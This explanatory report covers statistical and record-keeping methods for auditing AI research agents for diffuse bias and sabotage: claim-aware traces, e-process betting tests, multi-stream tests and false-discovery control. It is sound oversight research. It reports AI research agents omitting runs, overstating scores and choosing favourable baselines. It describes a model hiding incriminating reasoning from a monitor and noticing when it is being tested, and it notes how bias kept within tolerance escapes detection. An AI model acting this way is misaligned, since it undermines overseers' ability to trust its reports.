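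The records don't show why the agent chose those three runs, so the investigator can't call it sabotage. The laboratory can still correct the report and change its reporting software to average all finished runs except those the agent lists as excluded. It can also search its records for other reports by the same model that omit runs, and check whether they favour the same kind of conclusion.

### What current systems record

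Much of the necessary software already exists. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes tracing tools that log prompts, replies, tool calls and token counts; experiment trackers that store each run's settings and scores; and version control systems that keep the history of code and data. But none of these tools has a standard way to link a sentence in a paper to the result that supports it. Two laboratories could each log every call to a model and still have no common way to answer the same question about a claim.

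The records are also often private or incomplete. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a survey that found that published AI-scientist systems seldom reveal the seeds, traces and intermediate outputs needed to check a result. The incomplete files in *Into the Unknown* are another reason for the platform to keep the records.

Yin and colleagues propose a claim-aware trace, which gives each claim its own entry in the log. In one of their examples, an agent's draft gives a score of 87.4, but the experiment recorded 84.7. The trace would contain these steps:

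1. The system saves the experiment's results and the draft paper, each with its own identifier and hash.
2. An extraction program finds the claim in the draft and gives it an identifier too.
3. The system links the claim to the results it cites, down to the exact field that should contain the number.
4. A checking program reads 84.7 from that field, compares it with 87.4, and records a failure along with its own version number.

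An auditor could then search the log for every claim in the final paper that failed a check or has no evidence, without reading thousands of model calls. If the agent corrects a failed claim, the original version stays in the log, so the auditor could also count how often a model's first drafts overstate its results, even if the final papers are accurate.

The trace would also record discarded candidates and human instructions. An auditor could therefore use it to detect that a person had published the best of several reports, but only if the person made that choice on the platform. Replaying an agent can't reveal this kind of selection.

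This is still a design, and Yin and colleagues have not tested whether such traces help people find unsupported claims faster, though they suggest experiments to do so. The claim-to-evidence checker described earlier works on ordinary files, but it could certify only about a quarter of results. Explicit links should let it check many more, provided the agent makes them honestly. A claim linked to the wrong experiment could still pass the check if the program compares only their numbers.

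### The cost and privacy of full logs

Basic records take up little space. If the identifiers, hashes, settings and scores for one run fill 10 kilobytes, a million runs need 10 gigabytes. Trained models are far larger: one with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 14 gigabytes, so keeping one from each of a million runs would take 14 million gigabytes.

Yin and colleagues suggest saving identifiers and hashes for most files and fuller evidence for selected claims. However, a hash can prove that a file is the original but can't restore a deleted one. A laboratory might keep all the models behind its safety conclusions and a random selection of the rest. It should make that selection after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't predict it.

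Full logs can also expose personal data, trade secrets or dangerous experimental details, especially to outside auditors. Under the proposal, a laboratory could hide the contents of a record but not the fact that it exists. An auditor would see that run 212 took place, when it finished and why its contents are hidden, and could still include it in the count of finished runs. Without that entry, nobody could tell whether the evidence was confidential or missing.

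The laboratory could still delete the entry itself. Each entry can contain the hash of the one before it, so that removing or changing an entry creates a detectable mismatch. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so an outside party should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash.

### Complete records of an unfair experiment

A badly designed experiment can still satisfy all the equations. An agent could compare its method with an outdated baseline on a benchmark that happens to suit the method, then run exactly what it planned and report every result. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a trace can accurately record a biased benchmark.

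An auditor could use the records to detect some unfair comparisons, such as when an agent tuned its own method far more than the baseline, or tested four benchmarks and reported the best three. But an agent that can predict which benchmarks will favour its method doesn't need to try the others, so the records would contain no discarded runs. The auditor would then need an expert to judge whether the comparison was fair.

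## How many outputs does it take to detect a small bias spread across them?

Once an auditor has recorded which conclusion each small discrepancy or debatable choice favours, looking for diffuse bias is mostly counting. If an agent has no preference, about half of its choices should favour the hypothesis it is testing. The smaller the bias, the more choices the auditor has to count before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the imbalance.

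### Halving the bias quadruples the sample

Suppose each of n independent outputs contains one such choice, and the choice favours the hypothesis 50% of the time in sound work. If the outputs are sound, the observed share that favours the hypothesis will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level flags any share more than 1.96 standard deviations from 50%.

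The power of a test is its chance of detecting a bias of a given size. For 80% power, the true share must lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the alarm threshold, so that only a fifth of samples fall short of it. If b is the distance between the true share and 50%, then

b = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n, which gives n = (1.4/b)² = 1.96/b²

The required sample therefore grows with the inverse square of the bias. The spread is slightly smaller when the true share isn't 50%, and the table accounts for this, so a share of 60% needs 194 outputs rather than 196.

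| True share favouring the hypothesis | Outputs needed | Observed share that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 64.3% |
| 60% | 194 | 57.0% |
| 55% | 783 | 53.5% |
| 52% | about 4,900 | 51.4% |
| 51% | about 19,600 | 50.7% |

Numerical scores follow the same rule. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI edits to large code files, calculates the smallest effect it could have detected as a multiple of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the measured differences. Suppose an auditor compares agents' reported scores with independent measurements, and the differences have a standard deviation of 2 points. Detecting an average inflation of 0.5 points takes about 125 results, and detecting 0.1 points takes about 3,100.

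By the same rule, detecting a bias confined to one topic takes far more outputs if the auditor pools all topics. If 60% of an agent's choices favour one side in its safety research, but safety makes up only 5% of its work, the overall share is 50.5%. Detecting that takes about 78,000 outputs. An auditor who tests safety research separately needs 194 safety outputs, or about 3,900 outputs in total. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) found the same effect in simulations of a monitor for AI products. When quality fell slightly on a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop at any of three sampling rates, while one that tracked each topic separately did.

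### Outputs that share a cause

These sample sizes assume independent outputs. An agent that settles on a weak baseline may use it in ten comparisons, and all ten will then lean the same way for one reason. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike the outputs in a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outputs from different groups and 1 if they always agree. If n outputs come in groups of m, they are worth only

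n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 4,900 choices from 490 projects with ten choices each, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about 2,600. The auditor would need about 930 projects to detect a share of 52%.

The loss can be much larger. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of how well models recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, generated about 45 questions from each of its rules. A model's answers to questions from the same rule were so strongly correlated (ρ ≈ 0.9) that the whole benchmark provided only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns of the same problem in safety tests that generate their prompts from a modest number of templates.

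Asking an AI judge to grade the same output many times adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025), seven small and medium-sized open models each judged ten times whether each answer to a set of reasoning questions was correct. On the part of the benchmark split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

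If all the outputs belong to one group, n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive this limit for repeated answers to one question. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand answers provide about as much information as ten independent ones.

The ceiling applies to the outputs of one model if the auditor wants to know whether it leans more than sound models do, but not if the auditor only wants to measure its share. Suppose sound models have harmless tendencies, so that their long-run shares vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation is then 0.05²/0.25, or 0.01, and even a million outputs from one model provide no more information about whether it leans unusually far than 100 independent ones would. The auditor could establish that the model's share is 52% and still have no reason to suspect it, because many sound models would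 lean as far. To learn what range is normal, the auditor needs outputs from other models.

### Fifty-two tests a year

If a laboratory audits continuously by testing each week's outputs separately at the 5% level, and nothing is wrong, it has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm in a year.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) uses it to check forecasts at ten confidence levels at once. To keep the yearly false-alarm rate below 5%, each of 52 weekly tests must use a level of about 0.1%. Each then needs about 2.2 times as many outputs as an uncorrected test to detect the same bias. Each test also leaves out the evidence from earlier weeks.

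The auditor could instead retest all the data collected so far. Because these tests overlap, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is lower, at about 32% for equal weekly batches, but it keeps rising as long as the auditor keeps testing. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who continuously checks an ordinary p-value is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

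Li tested methods for detecting when an AI judge starts to score differently, by having it regrade items that people had already labelled. A common method repeats an ordinary test on the most recent results whenever a new score arrives. On two datasets in which the judge never changed, this method raised a false alarm in 75% and 67% of simulated runs. A test based on an e-process did so in about 3%, within its permitted false-alarm rate of 10%.

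### Betting against the null hypothesis

An e-process is a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that stays valid however often the auditor checks it. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains the method as a betting game. The auditor starts with $1 and, before seeing each output, bets on which side it will favour. The odds are fair if the null hypothesis is true, so a large profit is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

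Let Z be +1 if the output favours the hypothesis and −1 if it doesn't. The auditor stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth, with a positive λ for a bet on +1 and a negative λ for a bet on −1. After output t, the wealth is

W(t) = W(t − 1) × (1 + λ(t) × Z(t))

The auditor can use all the earlier outputs to choose each stake, but must choose it before seeing the next output. If sound work favours each side equally often, Z averages zero, so the expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it, whatever the stake.

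Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can produce a large profit. If the null hypothesis is true, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is $20. If the chance of ever reaching $20 were higher than 5%, an auditor who stopped at $20 would leave with more than the original $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

In the table, an auditor always bets half of their current wealth that the next output will favour the hypothesis. Each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and each loss halves it.

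| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the hypothesis? | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wealth ($) | 1.50 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 4.27 | 6.41 | 9.61 | 14.42 | 21.62 |

The alarm comes at the thirteenth output, after eleven wins. An auditor who had planned to stop at the twelfth, holding $14.42, could have continued. With an ordinary test, extending the sample because the result is nearly significant raises the false-positive rate.

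Staking half the wealth suits a large bias. If the true share is 60%, an auditor who does this will usually lose money in the long run, because a loss halves the wealth while a win raises it by only half. The best constant stake against a share of 60% is 20%, which reaches $20 after about 150 outputs on average and within about 220 outputs 80% of the time. A one-sided test carried out only once needs about 153 outputs for the same 80% chance of detecting the bias, so the auditor needs about 40% more outputs to be able to check at any time. Against a share of 52%, the best stake is 4% and the average wait is about 3,800 outputs, so the inverse-square rule still holds.

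An auditor rarely knows the size of a bias in advance, so a program usually adjusts the stake as results come in. If the direction is also unknown, the auditor can start with 50 cents on each side and add up the two accounts.

Accountants can use the same method to decide how many transactions to check by hand. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the auditor simultaneously bets against every possible value of the misstated share of a company's transactions. Each checked transaction updates all the bets, and the auditor rules out any value whose bet has grown large enough. The auditor stops checking when the remaining values lie in a narrow enough range. An AI system's guesses about which transactions are wrong can speed this up. If the guesses are useless, the method adjusts to ignore them, and its conclusions remain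 valid.

### Many topics, one alarm

Testing each topic separately avoids diluting a bias, but it creates another multiple-testing problem, and a bias spread over every topic may be too weak to show in any one of them. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies ways to combine the evidence. It follows k streams of results, each with its own bettor, and tests the global null hypothesis that no stream is biased.

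The usual method compares the wealth of the most successful of the k bettors with a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of k/α instead of 1/α. The alternatives are to average all the wealths or multiply them together, both of which keep the threshold at 1/α.

Suppose an auditor follows 100 research topics, with one bettor for each, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. In the first case below, one bettor has $5,000 and the other 99 have 90 cents each. In the second, every bettor has $1.05.

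| Test | Alarm threshold | Strong bias in one topic | Slight bias in every topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2,000 | 5,000 (alarm) | 1.05 |
| Average | 20 | 50.9 (alarm) | 1.05 |
| Product | 20 | 0.15 | 131.5 (alarm) |
| Balanced | 20 | 25.5 (alarm) | 66.3 (alarm) |

The maximum works well when only a few streams are biased, because the other streams don't affect it. The product works badly in that case, because 99 small losses multiply to almost nothing and cancel the one large gain. When every bettor has made a small profit, the product compounds the profits, while the maximum and the average stay close to $1.

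The balanced test, which Bharti and colleagues propose, puts half of the initial dollar on the average and half on the product. Its wealth is always at least half that of the better of the two, so it reaches 20 no later than the better one reaches 40. Wealth grows exponentially once the bets are paying, so going from 20 to 40 usually doesn't take long.

They also derived upper limits on the expected waiting time. For a bias in one stream, the limit for the maximum and the average grows only with the logarithm of the number of streams, while the limit for the product grows faster than the number of streams. For a bias in every stream, the leading term for the product shrinks in proportion to 1/k, but only when the permitted false-alarm rate is very small. The full formula also contains a term that doesn't shrink, because each bettor has to learn how to bet, so an auditor with 100 biased streams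 shouldn't expect an alarm 100 times sooner.

Simulations with 250 streams and a false-alarm rate of 1% matched the theory. When only a few streams were biased, the maximum and the average raised the earliest alarms, and the product had still not raised one after 1,000 steps. With 30% of the streams biased, all the tests took roughly 140 to 200 steps. With 75% biased, the product and the balanced test needed 50 steps or fewer, while the maximum and the average took longer. The balanced test was close to the fastest in every case.

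Each step adds one result from every stream, so 50 steps produce 12,500 results. The simulated scores averaged 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to a 55% share of yes-or-no choices, but they had only about a fifth of the variance of such choices. Detecting the same bias by counting choices would therefore take correspondingly longer.

Bharti and colleagues also tested a medical AI model on ten kinds of image, such as chest X-rays and mammograms. Its predictions were noticeably biased on eight of the ten, and the product and the balanced test detected the bias first. When they then corrected the predictions for every kind except colon endoscopy, the maximum and the average were fastest, and the balanced test was nearly as quick.

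### What the combined tests miss

For an auditor of research agents, the product is the natural test for a bias spread across many topics, and the maximum is the natural test for a bias confined to one. Neither will catch sabotage that consists of a single output, such as a falsified safety evaluation. Bharti and colleagues cap each stake at half the bettor's wealth, so one output can multiply that wealth by at most 1.5. Even if every bet wins, the wealth takes at least eight outputs to reach 20 and at least 19 to reach 2,000.

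The product also needs independent streams, which may be hard to find when copies of one model do all the work. Suppose two bettors each play a fair game that leaves them with either $2 or nothing, with equal probability. If the streams are independent, the product is $4 a quarter of the time and otherwise zero, so it averages $1. If the streams are identical, the product is $4 half the time and averages $2, so the combined game isn't fair and Ville's inequality doesn't apply. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang prove in *E-values* (2019) that multiplying is valid for independent evidence. Averaging is safer when streams may share errors, because the average of several fair games is fair even if they all have the same result. The balanced test includes the product, so it has the same problem.

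An alarm from the global test means only that at least one stream is biased. The bettors in the study could bet in either direction, so streams biased in opposite directions would all increase the product. An auditor who suspects that a model is making safety methods look useless should therefore allow bets in that direction only. Otherwise, harmless biases that cancel out could trigger the alarm.

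### Following a suspicion

An auditor who notices something odd in one topic will want to look at more of it. Choosing the next case based on earlier results can invalidate the error rate of an ordinary test, but a test based on betting allows it.

Zhou and colleagues built an auditing method on this freedom. It tests two opposing null hypotheses. The first is that the system performs adequately on every group that makes up at least 5% of its inputs, and rejecting it means the system fails the audit. The second is that the auditor will find a failing group within a fixed budget of cases, and rejecting it means the system passes. A failure can come at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can meaningfully declare a pass before the auditor has used the whole budget, because the auditor might still find a failing group.

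They simulated a system that did worse on the chemistry questions in the GPQA science test. An auditor that knew where the weakness lay could reach a verdict after as few as 15 to 25 cases. This is far below the 194 outputs in the first table because the weakness could be large and the auditor wasted no cases elsewhere. An auditor that had to learn where to look needed more cases, but still detected the weakness much more often than auditors with a fixed sampling plan.

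They then audited a system that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

The auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a serious weakness. Their verdicts were statistically correct, because a pass means only that the auditor's search found nothing. A laboratory that reports its agents passed an audit should therefore say how the auditor searched.

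### Stopping a single run

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to one agent's run while it is in progress. A second model, the verifier, scores each step. The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. After each step, the method divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failing run by their probability in a successful one. The method stops the run if this ratio grows large enough.

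With exact probabilities, this ratio would be an e-process and the threshold would be 1/α. But Sadhuka and colleagues had to estimate the probabilities from labelled runs, usually a few hundred, and errors in the estimates can break the guarantee. So they took a separate set of successful runs, recorded the highest ratio each run reached, and set the threshold from those values.

The allowed false-alarm rate on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, was 40%. The method caught 78% of failing runs and stopped 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's scores directly caught 84% of failing runs but stopped 60% of successful ones. A false-alarm rate of 40% may be acceptable for saving computing time, but it would be far too high for accusing an agent of bias.

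The method also needs examples of both good and bad runs that resemble the ones it will monitor, and few such examples exist for biased research. A new model would require new examples, because its successful runs might look different to the verifier.

### Every test needs an expected value

All these tests require the auditor to already know the average score in sound work. The examples above used 50%, but the actual average may be higher, as it probably is for bug fixes.

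Suppose a sound model's true figure is 52%, but an auditor tests it against 50%. The chance of a false alarm is 80% after 4,900 outputs, and a false alarm is almost certain after 20,000. Betting tests have the same problem, because Ville's inequality holds only if the odds are fair. The expected value has to come from a trusted source, such as the human-run projects discussed earlier. Before monitoring began, Li measured the AI judge's usual disagreement with existing human ratings of 200 items.

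Even a good estimate will be slightly wrong, and a large enough sample will reveal the error, as it does in tests of Benford's law. Valentin recommends building a tolerance into the hypothesis so that the test ignores deviations too small to matter. An auditor could test whether the share is above 52% instead of whether it differs from 50%. A model with a share of 53% is then only one point over the limit, and detecting a one-point gap takes about four times as many outputs as detecting a two-point gap. An agent that keeps its bias within the tolerance will be flagged no more often than a sound one.

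## What do false positives mean for the use of these tests?

An alarm can be wrong even when the auditor knows what sound work looks like and has allowed for repeated testing. If nearly all outputs are sound, a test that wrongly flags a few percent of the sound ones can raise more false alarms than true ones. The auditor needs to know how common bad outputs are, as well as how accurate the test is.

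### Counting the flags

Suppose research agents produce 10,000 outputs, of which 100 (1%) are bad. A test flags 80% of bad outputs (its sensitivity) and 5% of sound ones (its false-positive rate). It will flag 80 bad outputs and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 80 of the 575 flags, about 14%, are correct. This share is the test's positive predictive value, and it changes with the base rate of bad outputs even when the test stays the same.

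| Base rate | Bad outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer as a formula. If π is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, then

positive predictive value = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

A flag multiplies the odds that an output is bad by s/f, which is 16 here. The odds are 1 to 99 before the test and 16 to 99 after it. The flag is strong evidence, but the output is still probably sound.

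The last row of the table matters because researchers often evaluate detectors on collections in which half the items are bad. With access to logs and code, the automated auditor that Luo and colleagues tested caught 78% of flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. In their half-flawed collection, 72% of its flags would be right. If only 1% of projects were flawed, under 3% of its flags would be right. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) makes the same point about detectors of AI-written essays, with an example in which the share of correct flags falls from 95% to 16% when AI-written essays become rare. Human auditors barely beat chance in the Redwood Research experiment *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, and at a base rate of 1%, fewer than 2% of their flags would be right.

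A 5% false-positive rate means that a test flags 5% of good outputs. Reading it as a 95% chance that a flagged output is bad is a mistake known in law as the prosecutor's fallacy. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to AI-generated science, where a convincing-looking paper may be almost as easy to produce for a false finding as for a true one. In that case s/f is close to 1, and the paper's appearance is almost no evidence that the finding is true.

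Some papers also use the term "false-positive rate" differently. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses it for the share of a reviewer's flags on clean papers that experts judged clearly false. On machine-learning papers, a more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9, but its "false-positive rate" rose from 9% to 13% because its total flags fell from 131 to 69. An auditor can't use such a figure as f in Bayes' rule.

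### Adding a second test

The auditor could run a second test, with the same error rates, on the 575 flagged outputs. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first test's, it would flag 64 of the 80 bad outputs and about 25 of the 495 sound ones. About 72% of the outputs that fail both tests would be bad, but the auditor would catch only 64 of the original 100 bad outputs instead of 80.

An auditor who instead flags outputs that fail either test catches 96 bad outputs but also flags about 965 sound ones, so only 9% of the flags are right. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found a similar problem in a system that combined several detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the system's flags would be right, compared with 57% for one of the detectors used alone.

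The figure of 72% also depends on the tests' errors being independent. An honest agent that restarts many crashed jobs may fail both a comparison of launched runs with reported runs and a comparison of processor time with conclusions. If the second test always gave the same result as the first, the share of correct flags would stay at 14%.

AI judges do tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. If the false alarms of the auditor's two tests overlapped to that extent, the second test would flag about 191 of the 495 sound outputs instead of 25, and only 25% of the outputs that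 failed both tests would be bad.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models' errors were about as correlated across developers as within one, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found more similarity within a developer. Both found that accurate models shared more of their errors. Small open models shared few errors with leading ones, but they were wrong so often that adding them did not improve on the majority vote of the three leading judges. Using a different type of AI judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of judge, and that using one after the other gained little.

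A second test is more likely to help if it uses different evidence from the first. For example, if an AI reviewer has already read the paper, the second test could check billing records. The auditor can measure how often the tests share false positives by running both on outputs already known to be sound and counting how many fail both.

### What wrong predictions cost accountants

Accountants have estimated the cost of these errors. The Kelley School of Business illustrates Beneish and Vorst's findings with an example of 10,000 listed companies, 60 of them fraudulent. The newer prediction models catch 42 of the frauds but also flag 3,976 honest companies, so about 1% of the companies they flag are fraudulent.

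Beneish and Vorst compared the benefit of correctly predicting a fraud with the cost of a false alarm, separately for auditors, investors and regulators. For auditors, all seven models cost more than they saved, even among companies where misreporting was more likely.

Beneish later gave the figures behind this conclusion. Predicting a fraud saves an audit firm $156 million on average, and a false alarm costs it $1.2 million, so a model pays for itself if it raises fewer than 130 false alarms per fraud caught. A model that caught 70% of frauds and flagged 40% of non-fraud cases would have caught 217 frauds between 1979 and 2016 and raised about 54,400 false alarms, or 250 per fraud caught. The false alarms would have cost auditors $65 billion, and catching the frauds would have saved them $34 billion.

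A few enormous frauds account for much of the average saving. The median saving is only $6.5 million and the median false alarm costs $0.3 million, so the break-even point would be about 22 false alarms per fraud. Part of the cost comes from investigating every flagged company carefully. Audit firms' lawyers also worry that false alarms could lead to lawsuits.

According to a longer summary by Beneish and Vorst, for investors the M-score and the strict F-score were worth using in general, but the other models were worth using only among companies at extreme risk of misreporting. Regulators could benefit from using several of the models, because they can open only a limited number of investigations, which limits the cost of false alarms. When a regulator refuses a freedom-of-information request about a company, the refusal can hint at an investigation, but a wrongly suspected company loses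 relatively little market value as a result.

These calculations count a flag as false if nobody ever exposed a fraud at the company. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* asks whether the known cases are only a small part of all fraud. If two frauds went undetected for every known one, and the models flagged the undetected ones just as often, 126 of the 4,018 flags in the example of 10,000 companies would be right instead of 42, which is still only about 3%.

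### A screen of 2.6 million cancer papers

Paper mills are businesses that fabricate research papers and sell them to people who want publications. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. They then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers from 1999 to 2024 to estimate how many resembled paper-mill papers, and the model flagged 261,245 (9.87%).

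In both of Scancar and colleagues' validation sets, the model caught 87% of the suspected paper-mill papers. It wrongly flagged 12 of 275 presumably genuine papers (4.4%) in one set and 27 of 3,100 (0.9%) in the other. The researchers calculate that if 10% of cancer papers came from paper mills, about 70% of the flags would be correct.

That calculation uses the higher false-positive rate, but with that rate and a base rate of 10% the model would have flagged about 13% of papers, more than it did. The share of flagged papers, q, itself contains information about the base rate:

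π = (q − f) / (s − f)

| False-positive rate | Estimated base rate | Flags that are right | Papers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 6.7% | 59% | about 108,000 |
| 0.9% | 10.4% | 92% | about 21,000 |

Either way, most flags would be right, but the model would also flag tens of thousands of genuine papers. It flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, so its false-positive rate on those papers can't have been much above 1%. This favours the lower rate, though recent genuine papers may look more like paper-mill papers than older ones did.

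The actual false-positive rate could also be higher than in either validation set. Scancar and colleagues chose their genuine papers from prestigious journals and from countries with few or no known paper-mill cases, because a random sample would have included undetected paper-mill products. Only 5% of the genuine papers used to develop the model came from Chinese institutions, and all of those had appeared in four leading journals. The model flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers, but a routine, honest study from a Chinese hospital may resemble a paper-mill product more than an article in *Cell*.

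Of the paper-mill papers the model missed, 90% were Chinese. Scancar and colleagues find this reassuring, since a model biased against Chinese authors might be expected to flag their papers too readily. But Chinese institutions produced a large share of the known paper-mill papers, so they would account for most of the misses anyway. Investigating a random sample of the flagged papers would be a better check.

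### Rare flags and rare misconduct

AI companies already run monitors that raise serious alarms very rarely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model completed the final turn of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's internal records, and a monitor graded each result for misaligned behaviour. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. Severity 4, the highest level, covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

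Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and none at severity 4. The older GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. The monitor checked for overreach in coding rather than biased research, but the results illustrate why a test for rare misconduct needs a very low false-positive rate. A test with a 5% rate would have flagged about 2,700 harmless tasks.

The flag rate can be much higher or lower than the true rate of serious cases. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.06% of harmless tasks, nearly all 34 flags would be false. If it raised no false alarms but caught only one in ten serious cases, there would have been about 340 serious cases, or 0.6% of tasks. OpenAI reports that severity 4 has appeared only as a false positive or in artificial tests of the monitor.

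The monitor could miss serious cases because it relies partly on a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so the fall from 73 flags to 34 may partly reflect misconduct being harder to see. Astra also showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tested Astra separately, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way because of this awareness.

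Alarms have been even rarer in use inside OpenAI. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, in tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported, which is some evidence of its sensitivity, but only to misconduct that people noticed.

### Limiting the share of false flags

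An auditor can also decide in advance what share of flags may be false on average. This average is called the false discovery rate, and a search that flags nothing counts as zero. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a method for keeping the rate at or below the chosen level, and the auditor doesn't need to know the base rate to use it.

Suppose an auditor tests ten projects and wants a false discovery rate of at most 10%. The p-values, in order, are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035, 0.060, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. The limit for the smallest is 10% divided by ten, or 0.01, and each later p-value has a limit 0.01 higher than the one before. The auditor finds the last p-value within its limit and flags that project and all those before it. The fourth p-value, 0.035, is below its limit of 0.04, and every later one is above its limit, so the auditor flags four projects. A Bonferroni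 correction at the same level would flag only two, because it limits the chance of even one false flag.

The guarantee covers the flags as a group, but the project with a p-value of 0.035 is more likely to be a false alarm than the one with 0.001. The original method also requires p-values that are independent or related in certain ways, which is hard to ensure when copies of one model produce all the research.

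A version that uses the betting tests described earlier avoids that requirement. With 100 research topics and a target of 10%, the auditor can flag one topic if its bettor has turned $1 into at least $1,000. The auditor can flag ten topics if each of their bettors has turned $1 into at least $100.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this correction at Google DeepMind on AI systems that look for patterns in other models' behaviour. Without the correction, between 40% and 95% of the patterns the systems reported were false. It brought the rate down to about the 10% target, but the systems then found 36% fewer true patterns on average.

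The loss in detection can be far greater when bad outputs are rare. In the example of 10,000 outputs, suppose the scores of good and bad outputs each follow a bell curve, with a higher average for bad outputs. To keep false flags to 10% of all flags, the auditor would have to raise the threshold until the test caught about 13 of the 100 bad outputs instead of 80.

### Flagging a project or a model

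The auditor may learn more from the total number of flags than from individual ones. If all 10,000 outputs were sound, the test would flag about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of 22. It flagged 575, and a total that high would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000. The auditor can therefore be fairly sure that some outputs are bad, but can't tell which ones, because 86% of the flags are false.

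*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) credits the statistician John Tukey with proposing this kind of second-level test. In Tukey's story, a young scientist runs 250 tests and celebrates 11 results significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce about 12.5. Tukey measured the excess over chance in standard deviations, which gives −0.43 for the scientist and 3.4 for the auditor.

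Donoho and Jin's version, higher criticism, checks many significance levels and uses the largest excess, because the auditor can't know in advance which level will show the evidence. In one simulation, they ran a million tests in which one in 1,000 had a real effect, equal to two standard deviations. Their method could reliably distinguish this collection from one with no real effects. Picking out the real effects would have been hopeless, since about 22,700 of the other tests would exceed two standard deviations by chance, compared with about 500 of the real ones. They also prove that for some combinations of rarity and weakness, an auditor can detect that effects exist but can't identify them. *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features* (2011) likewise describes identification as much harder than detection.

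When bias is spread across a model's projects, there may be no separate set of bad projects to identify, so the auditor has to judge the model's output as a whole. A laboratory can respond to an alarm about the model with measures that address the whole output, such as having another model repeat a sample of the work or widening the margins of error on its conclusions, but the alarm is not a reason to reject any individual paper.

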